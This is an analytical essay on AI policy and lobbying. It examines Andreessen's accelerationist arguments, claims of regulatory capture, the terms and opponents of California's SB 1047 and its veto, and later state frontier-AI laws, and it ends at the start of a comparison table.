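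The manifesto's strongest moral claim is that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Andreessen mentions deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. If AI can prevent these deaths, delaying it does real harm, and people who propose regulation should count that harm. But he doesn't count the lives that regulation could save. Suppose that AI would save a million lives a year and a rule delayed it by six months, so that 500,000 lives were lost. If the rule also reduced the probability of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people by more than 0.05 percentage points, it would on average save more lives than were lost to the delay.

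The claim about delay depends on the claim that AI is safe. If AI poses no danger, every delay is a pure loss, but if it poses even a slight danger, the answer depends on how much the rule reduces it. A rule that delayed medicine and made nobody safer would fail this test, which is a good reason to aim rules at dangerous models instead of AI in general. Calling delay "murder" doesn't change the calculation, and taken literally, the word would also apply to an investor who turned down a promising medical AI company.

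Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture about 2% of the value their technologies create, while the rest goes to society. This is a partial answer to the charge of self-interest, since a policy that enriched investors could enrich everyone else far more. However, an average over past innovations is weak evidence about a technology whose possible harms are in dispute.

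The manifesto endorses accelerationism, which Andreessen defines as deliberately propelling technological development. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism and technology as a single process escaping human control. Land did not mean this to be reassuring, but Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us".

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the work on AI risk. The early e/acc writers drew on physics to argue that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, and that life, markets and AI continue this process. They concluded that people should speed it up instead of trying to steer it centrally.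 They also said they had no particular allegiance to biological life, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's assurance that machines will serve people. Even if matter does tend towards forms that use more energy, it doesn't follow that people should speed the process up.

Andreessen's manifesto explicitly connects him with the movement. Its list of "patron saints" begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, the pseudonymous accounts that did most to establish e/acc. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that @BasedBeffJezos belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded a company to build AI hardware, so he too had a business that would benefit from faster development. Many people who used the label were probably just expressing optimism about technology. Andreessen Horowitz has not distanced itself from the manifesto, and in January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto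 with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast discussion of the text.

### "The Little Tech Agenda"

By July 2024 the argument had become a political programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, which they call "Little Tech", and promised to support or oppose politicians on that issue alone, regardless of party. They wrote that large companies use regulation "to strangle startup competition in the cradle". They linked this to productivity growth, which they said was lower than before the 1970s despite computers and the internet.

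Productivity growth has many causes, and the agenda does not estimate how much of the slowdown comes from regulatory capture. It devotes surprisingly little space to AI. Andreessen and Horowitz say agencies are being allowed to use investigations, prosecutions and threats against AI companies, as they say happened with blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. They do not name an AI law or discuss whether an exemption for small companies would solve the problem.

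Several of their other complaints concern how venture funds get paid. They oppose a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets the owner has not yet sold) and say it would kill both startups and the venture industry. They also object when regulators stop large companies from buying startups. These purchases are one of the main ways funds turn their shares into cash, but they can also remove future competitors, so someone concerned only with keeping incumbents in check would at least hesitate to defend them.

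### The China argument

In the 2023 essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. He expects the Chinese government to use AI to control its population and to export the same system to other countries. He argues that America should therefore adopt AI as fast as possible, following Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose."

Andreessen knew that this argument worked in Washington. According to Fortune (2023), he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he could have two very different conversations about AI with the same person, depending on whether China came up. If it didn't, the conversation was about a government that disliked technology companies. He may still believe the argument, and investors are not the only people who fear China's government.

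The argument's strength against a particular rule depends on how much the rule would slow American developers. A six-month wait for a licence might matter a great deal in a close race, while publishing test results probably would not. Wanting America to win is also in some tension with wanting open models to spread freely, because anyone in China can download an open-weight model too.

In a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz argues that American AI secrets were never safe and that the country whose open models spread most widely will also spread its values. His example is DeepSeek, whose success does show that keeping American models closed did not prevent strong Chinese ones. As evidence that secrets leak, he points out that Google and OpenAI employ many Chinese nationals, but nationality is not evidence that someone passes on secrets. He also blames Biden's policy for locking innovation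 away, although companies such as OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep their best models closed and no federal law required it.

### The meetings with Biden officials

In November 2024 Andreessen told Rogan about meetings with Biden administration officials that spring, which he called the most alarming he had ever attended. By his account, quoted in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, the officials said there would be a few large AI companies, "completely regulated and controlled by the government", and told his firm not to bother with startups. He repeated the story to the journalist Bari Weiss in December. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dated the meetings to May and reported that they played a key role in his endorsement of Donald Trump.

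On their own podcast, as quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, the partners said they had met White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. This confirms that they had access to senior officials, but not that any of these officials made the remark. Andreessen told Rogan and Weiss only that "they" said it.

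Altman called the story a "conspiracy theory" on Weiss's podcast, according to *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*, from the minor news site All Global News. OpenAI would obviously have benefited from such a plan, so Altman had a reason to deny it, and he may not have known what officials told other people. In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, revived the account and said that the officials behind the policy had since gone to work for the AI lab Anthropic, according to an approving report by the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks was citing Andreessen's interview with Weiss, so his remarks add prominent support for the account but no independent evidence.

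The administration's published policy was much milder. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations but did not require a licence. In July 2024 an agency in Raimondo's department recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. Andreessen and Horowitz published their agenda that month, about two months after the meetings. They did not mention any instruction to stop funding AI startups, which would have been their strongest example.

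They may have left it out from discretion, or because they still hoped to change the officials' minds. The claim is one participant's account of a conversation, and officials can say things in private that never become policy. Somebody in those meetings probably spoke favourably about a future with few AI companies, but it is much less likely that the administration had settled on a plan to bring it about.

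### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Andreessen supports the cartel claim by citing the American banking reform of 2010, after which the largest banks grew larger. But several of those banks had already taken over failing rivals in 2008, and the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s. The law may well have hurt small banks, as Peltzman believed, but the size of the surviving banks doesn't show how much.

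The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect and use personal data, is a better test. It applies to small firms as well as large ones, apart from a narrow exemption from some record-keeping, and economists have compared the markets it affected before and after it took effect in May 2018.

In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared the change in venture deals for EU companies with the change for American companies over the same period, to cancel out anything that affected both equally. In the first version of the paper, from 2018, the number of weekly EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. These effects are large but cover only the first months under the law. Investors may have postponed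 some deals until they understood it, and an unrelated boom in America would also have widened the gap.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined the outside companies that supply more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard measure of concentration rose by 17% as Google and Facebook gained relative to others. By the end of the year the overall changes had faded, but concentration stayed higher among advertising suppliers, which regulators had examined most closely.

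The longest-lasting damage may have been to new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps would have had few users, but nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer successes. The economists used a model of the market to estimate that the law reduced the benefit people got from apps by about a third, not counting the value of better privacy. Because the law affected apps sold worldwide, the study had to rely heavily on timing, so other changes in Google's store could explain part of the exit.

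Together the studies support Andreessen's prediction about how a broad rule affects small companies, but not his account of how such rules come about. A law can strengthen incumbents even when no one who stood to profit from it wanted it. Google and Facebook had not asked for the GDPR to protect themselves from startups, and American technology companies had lobbied to weaken it.

It is less clear how far the results apply to AI laws with size thresholds. Matt Perault, the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, told Lawfare that small companies do not bear compliance costs in the same way as large ones. He said in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* that some companies in the firm's portfolio may not have a general counsel. Both points are convincing for a law like the GDPR, but a high enough threshold would spare startups the kind of cost that probably drove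 many apps out of Google's store.

Other effects could remain even if a threshold exempts startups. The websites that dropped small suppliers may have done so because a large supplier looked safer under a new law. A hospital choosing an AI product might similarly prefer a regulated lab to an exempt startup. Investors might also hesitate if they expected lawmakers to lower the threshold later. And a startup could still lose the open-weight model it depends on. No GDPR study measured this last effect, so the argument for it has to come from the text of a particular AI law.

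### Does the rhetoric follow the money?

Ben Thompson, who interviewed Andreessen for Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, said he had mostly avoided interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard not to "talk one's book", or promote their own investments. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* goes much further, arguing that Andreessen's firm opposes consumer protection because enforcement would hurt its portfolio, and that many venture investors would prefer autocracy to accountability. The claim about consumer protection is at least plausible for some of the firm's companies, but a financial motive is far from enough evidence that many investors would prefer autocracy.

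Andreessen was complaining about regulatory capture long before ChatGPT, so he did not invent the argument to protect investments in AI. a16z's *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (December 2014) featured a tweet in which he called Utah's attempt to ban Zenefits a classic example of regulatory capture. Zenefits gave small businesses free personnel software and earned commissions by selling them insurance, in competition with established brokers. But his firm had invested in Zenefits earlier that year, so the tweet is weaker evidence that he held this belief independently of his investments. The belief may still have come before the investment, since someone who thinks that rules shelter incumbents will naturally look for startups that challenge them.

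In 2023 Andreessen wrote that startups should receive no government assistance, but a year later the agenda called for a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies succeed abroad. The proposed tax may also have mattered to him personally. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki cites a New York Times report that Biden's plan for a minimum tax on billionaires led Andreessen to shift his support to Trump. On taxes, acquisitions and government support, the firm's position matches its financial interests more closely than it matches a simple preference for small government or small companies.

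In November 2024, four months after the agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz issued a joint statement, *AI for startups* (Nadella, Smith and colleagues, 2024), with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. They wrote that Little Tech and Big Tech could work together. They asked for protection for open-source models and for regulation that targets misuse and whose benefits exceed its costs. They also wanted copyright law to let AI developers train on published work, and more government investment in AI, including purchases from startups, and they warned against new barriers to starting a business.

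Financial interests readily explain this alliance, though it is hard to reconcile with the claim that large companies want to stifle startups. Microsoft rents computing power to startups, including those that run open-weight models, so more startups mean more customers. In Stigler's terms, Microsoft's computing power and the startups' products are complements, like bread and butter. Looser copyright rules would save both sides money, and both prefer rules on how people use AI to rules on building it, at least for the products they sell now. Nadella and colleagues acknowledged that their companies "might not agree on everything" and did not mention licensing, which Microsoft had supported the year before.

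## California's SB 1047: its terms, its opponents and its supporters

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The California legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

SB 1047 spelled out its duties and thresholds, whereas the licensing proposals of 2023 had left most details open, so nobody could be sure whom they would help. Investors said the bill would burden startups and so help big technology companies, but most of those companies opposed it.

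### The duties and who had to meet them

The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Wages and data did not count towards the $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis for legislators, the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power. The bill therefore targeted the next generation of models.

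Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on additional data, had its own threshold. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on all the duties. From 2027 a state agency could have changed both computing thresholds every year, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

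The bill required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse and to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. They also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how they would test for dangers and when they would order a shutdown. They had to publish this protocol, with trade secrets and other sensitive passages removed.

Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably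 find elsewhere. It forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

From 2026 the bill would also have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year and a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. It gave the developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. Under the bill, the developer could not stop employees, contractors or unpaid advisers from telling the state about violations or catastrophic risks, or punish them for doing so.

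Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, except that employees could seek a court order against retaliation. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek court orders and damages, and the damages had no such cap. Developers could not use contracts to pass the liability on to their customers.

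The bill required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, similar to the customer checks Microsoft had proposed in 2023. It placed no developer duties on a startup that built a product on someone else's model or fine-tuned one for less than $10 million.

### What the August amendments changed

On 15 August, Wiener made the bill less strict in response to criticism from the industry, including Anthropic. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the main changes. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator. They required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety. They also prevented the attorney general from seeking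 civil penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent.

Before it was amended, SB 1047 required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments replaced these certificates with statements that carry less legal weight, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning was also new. It made little immediate difference, because the existing threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations already implied a cost of about $30 million, if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. But the earlier text would have let the new regulator lower the computing threshold for fine-tuning from 2027, with no dollar minimum to keep the rule from reaching small companies. No agency could change the new minimum, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

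Some changes from the June text to the final one did not favour the labs or startups. The final text required audits from 2026 instead of 2028. It also dropped rules that might have protected startups from their much larger suppliers. These rules would have made labs and cloud companies publish uniform prices and barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers.

### The investors' letters

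Y Combinator, which funds many very young startups, published an open letter against the bill in June. By then, about half of the young companies it supported worked on AI. More than 140 founders of AI startups signed the letter, warning that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent" (Geek News Central, 2024). They also argued that it could hamper open-source AI and "undermine competition" (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, 2024).

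Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) said in its own open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment. On 1 July, Wiener replied to both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He accused them of distorting the bill and complained that neither had sent him detailed proposals for improving it, although he had first approached Y Combinator in 2023. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that he had not appreciated how toxic the division over AI was.

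Andreessen Horowitz responded on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer (Andreessen Horowitz 2024). Four days later, the National Venture Capital Association wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. It argued that safety rules should be uniform across the country, and that California, which depends heavily on capital gains taxes, would lose revenue if even a few startups left (NVCA 2024).

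All of these letters predate the August amendments, so it is fair to judge them against the earlier text. NVCA, however, seems to have been working from a still older draft. It objected to a requirement that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a "hazardous capability", but the Assembly committee had replaced the concept of hazardous capabilities in June. NVCA also placed the proposed regulator in the Department of Technology, although the same amendments had moved it elsewhere, which looks more like carelessness than deceit.

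### Would the bill have burdened startups?

When a16z and NVCA wrote, the bill's published definition already required both 10²⁶ operations and a cost above $100 million, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained in July. a16z called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because, it said, even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above it. It pointed out that many AI startups, including several of its own, had raised well over $100 million. But the threshold applied to the cost of computing power for a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one training run.

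Judging by NVCA's own figures, the bill would have reached few startups. NVCA reported that more than 850 Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion in 2024, an average of about $36 million. A few very large deals probably account for much of the total, so the typical startup would have raised even less.

a16z also argued that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because modified copies, which the bill called derivatives, had no threshold of their own. The letter is right about the missing threshold but wrong about who had the duties. In the June text, a developer was someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the computing threshold. A startup that made smaller changes was not a developer, and the original developer had to answer for the risk.

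The letter argued that the fine-tuning threshold was already within reach because three existing models exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, by estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4. But these figures measured training from scratch, while the clause applied to fine-tuning a model that had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. None of the three met the bill's definition, and none came from a company that most people would call a startup.

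The firm argued more convincingly that many more models would soon pass 10²⁶ operations, because the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold each year. It compared the bill to 1990s export controls that defined a supercomputer by its speed and would have covered a modern smartphone. Ball made a similar point about fixed computing thresholds. But SB 1047 also had a dollar threshold, which a smartphone would not have met and which becomes harder to reach as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing power halved, a model that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill.

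More companies would still have crossed the bill's spending threshold as spending on AI grew, and the burden on a startup that did could have been heavy. If compliance cost $20 million, it would add about 17% to the cost of a $120 million training run but 2% to that of a $1 billion run. Startups also had reason to worry, at least until August, about the new regulator's power over the fine-tuning threshold. Wiener's assurance that the bill did not apply to startups was therefore too strong, but it was much closer to the truth than the claim that anyone who modified a model would be subject to the law.

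Y Combinator said that firms outside California would escape the bill. Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, but a16z pointed out that the text contained no such condition. The final definition of a developer doesn't contain one either. Wiener's intention was clear enough, but he could have written it into the bill. If courts had followed his reading, a lab that wanted Californian customers could not have avoided the bill by moving to Texas.

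### Would developers have gone to prison?

Y Combinator's letter falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill at that time required certificates under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. As Wiener pointed out, an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have been a crime.

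Andreessen Horowitz claimed more carefully that the bill created criminal liability "in some cases". It accepted that Wiener was generally right about perjury, but argued that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements about what a model might do. They might fear prosecution for leaving out an unlikely danger, and their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates less informative. A prosecutor would have struggled to prove that a mistaken forecast was a deliberate lie, but the fear could still have affected behaviour. The August amendments removed the problem.

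The argument about civil liability was more evenly balanced. Wiener said that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, while a16z replied that contracts between developers and users usually prevent claims for purely economic loss. That is a poor answer for the harms in the bill, since mass casualties are not a purely economic loss. However, the bill created new liability by letting the state sue a company for not following prescribed safety procedures. Wiener also went too far in saying that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, since the June text allowed action against an imminent threat to public safety as well.

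### Would the bill have harmed open-weight models?

The investors aimed much of their criticism at the "kill switch", the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. If the requirement had covered downloaded copies, developers could not have published models openly. Wiener said it applied only to models under the developer's control.

a16z noticed that the definition limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but did not attach those words to the covered model itself. This was a fair criticism of the drafting, though not a strong argument that the bill banned open models, because the same text classed an unmodified copy as a derivative. A downloaded copy was therefore outside the duty. The August amendments added the missing words.

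The firm also claimed that every model would need a kill switch, because a developer cannot know before training whether a model will be large enough for the bill to apply. But a company would know whether it was about to spend $100 million on computing power. The Assembly committee also explained that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware that trained or ran a model, so the model itself would not need a back door that hackers could exploit.

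A more serious difficulty was that the bill made the original developer responsible for modified copies of a model, including copies with the safeguards removed. An open-weight developer could not release a model if a modified copy would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The committee itself doubted that developers could meet this duty, because it covered copies that others had fine-tuned far more than it can take to change a model's behaviour. Developers would have been responsible for copies fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the computing power used in the original training. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, or small pieces of text. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

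The August amendments made the duty easier to meet by requiring reasonable care. They also changed the definition of a derivative, apparently by mistake, so that its literal wording covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. But an open-weight developer could not have relied on this gap, because it still had to assess the risks of modification in general, including the removal of safeguards.

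NVCA briefly objected to making developers certify a model's safety "even if someone removes all the protections" they had added. a16z's section on open-source models was mostly about a proposed advisory committee, which a16z feared would write extra rules for those models. The final bill had no such committee and instead reserved a seat for the open-source community on a nine-member board.

### What startups could have lost through their suppliers

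A startup with no duties under the bill could still have suffered if its supplier stopped releasing models. Meta was the most important such supplier. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), people had downloaded Llama 3 about 20 million times between April and August. Startups could have kept using existing versions, which were below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a later version might well have exceeded it. Meta would then have had to decide whether it was safe to release the weights.

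Under the bill, Meta could still have published its model if the model gave attackers no more help than they could find elsewhere, or if Meta had taken reasonable care and found no unreasonable risk. If its lawyers had seen a one in a thousand chance of a $5 billion judgment, the expected cost would have been $5 million, which Meta could easily have afforded. But a company that gives its model away has no sales to offset that risk, and executives may refuse even a small chance of a very large loss. Smaller open-weight developers would have had more reason to hesitate, once their models were large enough for the bill to apply.

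Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups using closed models faced a different danger, because they might suddenly lose access if the attorney general had a model shut down. This was possible, but it would have required a court order, which a court would presumably have issued only for a serious violation.

The supplier argument was the investors' best, since it did not depend on misreading the thresholds. It also matched their financial interests. Oddly, it got little space in the letters, perhaps because founders were more alarmed by the threat of prison than by the chance that Meta's lawyers would become cautious.

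NVCA still opposed the bill after the amendments met several of its objections. On 12 September, NVCA (2024) asked Newsom to veto it, citing inconsistent regulation, compliance costs and liability. The letter no longer mentioned prison or kill switches. It also did not mention the thresholds or explain which startups would have to pay the compliance costs.

### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

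Most of the companies that would have had to comply with the bill opposed it or wanted it changed. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that no large technology company had publicly supported it. It found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against the bill or belonged to groups that did, such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Companies don't necessarily agree with every position their trade groups take, so membership is weak evidence that Apple, Microsoft and Amazon opposed the bill.

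Anthropic told legislators in July that it could support the bill if they amended it. A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. That same week, OpenAI sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill.

| Party | Date in 2024 | Position | Stated reason |
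|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator | June | Opposed | Legal risk for founders; loss of talent; harm to open-source AI |
| Google | By July | Opposed unless amended | Wanted changes to the text |
| IBM | By July | Opposed | Not given in Transformer's report |
| Meta | July and August | Expressed concerns | Would discourage open releases; hard to fix by amendment |
| Anthropic | 23 July | Would support if amended | Objected to enforcement before any harm |
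| Andreessen Horowitz | 2 August | Opposed | Burden on startups; criminal liability; kill switch; harm to open-source AI |
| NVCA | 6 August and 12 September | Opposed, then requested a veto | Compliance costs; liability; need for national rules |
| Anthropic | Late August | Qualified support | Amended bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs |
| OpenAI | Late August | Opposed | Preferred federal rules; feared loss of innovation and talent |
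| Elon Musk | 26 August | Supported | AI could endanger the public, so it needs regulation like other risky products |
| More than 100 current and former lab employees | 9 September | Supported | The most powerful models might soon pose severe risks |

Musk's support went against his most direct financial interest, because he owned xAI, a lab that was training large models. He may have expected the bill to hurt OpenAI more, but he had warned about AI for years and had signed a public letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The employees' support is harder to explain by financial interest, since many of them presumably owned shares in their companies, and those who still worked there risked annoying their employers.

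Academics and politicians were also divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun opposed it. Several Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter but still found "substantial problems" with the bill.

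### Why most of the incumbents opposed it

The bill would have been a strange way for incumbents to suppress startups. The leading labs would have paid for audits and reports and faced legal risk, while their smaller rivals would have had almost no direct costs. The labs therefore could not have gained much in the way that Salop and Scheffman describe. Transformer likewise wrote that big technology companies probably opposed the bill because it targeted them.

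The extra cost of testing alone does not seem large enough to explain why leading labs opposed the bill. They had already promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If they were keeping that promise, the bill mostly required work they were already doing. It added a way for the state to punish them for doing that work badly.

Liability therefore seems more important. The bill gave labs new liability and stopped them from passing it on. A good safety protocol would count in a developer's favour, but the bill made this "relevant but not conclusive", so compliance did not guarantee protection. It also lacked the protection that Ball later proposed for certified developers. A profit-seeking lab would have good reason to oppose these terms, even if it expected to pass every audit.

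Anthropic's behaviour partly supports this explanation. It came to support the bill, cautiously, after amendments limited the penalties that could be imposed before any harm occurred and dropped the proposed regulator. But it could still have had to pay damages if its model contributed to a catastrophe, a risk that a lab concerned only with money would have been reluctant to accept. OpenAI faced much the same duties and opposed the amended bill, so the cost of the rules cannot fully explain the two companies' positions. They may have judged the risks differently, or Anthropic may have placed more value on its reputation for safety.

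OpenAI's preference for federal law is plausible, since a company that sells the same model everywhere would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Altman had also asked Congress to require licences, which would have been stricter than anything in SB 1047. But Congress had passed no such law, so rejecting the state bill meant having no binding rules for the time being. By 2025 OpenAI had moved away from licensing, which suggests it had come to want lighter rules as well as national ones.

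Closed labs might have gained from the bill, because the duty to consider modified copies could have discouraged Meta from releasing open-weight competitors. OpenAI and Google opposed it anyway, either because they expected this benefit to be small or because they cared more about their own liability. Meta would have faced both the liability and the added burden on open-weight releases, which is enough to explain its opposition.

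Some of the opposition was probably sincere disagreement about policy. Members of Congress did not have a lab's financial stake in the outcome, and even the committee that supported the bill had doubts about responsibility for modified models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also wanted a veto, argued that open weights improve safety because outsiders can find flaws and fix them. That argument is reasonable for most models but less convincing for one that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a fix does not reach copies people have already downloaded.

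The companies' positions are strong evidence against the idea that big labs wanted SB 1047 in order to keep startups out. They do not show that the bill was wise, since a company can oppose a rule because it would work or because it would be expensive and achieve little.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate had approved an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. After a summer of lobbying, the Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition had grown even though the bill had become milder. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records the veto of 29 September as the last action, and the legislature did not override it.

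In his veto message, Newsom accepted that AI needed safety rules. He objected that the bill applied to models based on size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom's reasoning overlaps slightly with NVCA's complaint that the bill regulated the technology instead of "specific high-risk applications". But the investors had feared that the bill would reach small companies, while Newsom faulted it for leaving out small models. A law that followed his reasoning could have placed duties on many startups that SB 1047 exempted, and their investors would have had far better grounds to object.

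The lobbying may have influenced Newsom even though he did not repeat its main argument. He could have vetoed the bill to keep the AI industry in California and given a different reason. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that also applied only to the largest models, so the size threshold was probably not the deciding reason for his veto.

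## State laws with size thresholds and the super PACs of the 2026 midterms

On 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener on the largest AI models. New York and Illinois enacted similar laws within ten months. The main duties in all three laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every startup a venture fund might invest in.

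Andreessen Horowitz kept arguing against state regulation of AI even though the size thresholds in these laws largely spare startups, which suggests that investors objected to SB 1047 for more than its cost to startups. The firm's two founders put $50 million into a political network that wanted a light national law to override state regulation. OpenAI's president gave to the same network, while Anthropic supported a rival one.

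### Three laws with the same thresholds

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. Its June 2025 report favoured transparency and accident reporting, and SB 53 follows some of its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the bill "very light-touch".

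The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and address them. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

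The law largely lets the company decide what its framework says, so a lab that set low standards, described them honestly and met them would probably comply.

A developer with less revenue must publish only a short report with each model, with facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks, and not punish safety staff who raise concerns. The law's fines apply only to the larger companies, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees can sue over retaliation.

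Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The version they passed in June was much stricter. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

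Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The provisions below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. A privately owned lab must also tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years, so a venture fund with a stake that large would appear in the filing.

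| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
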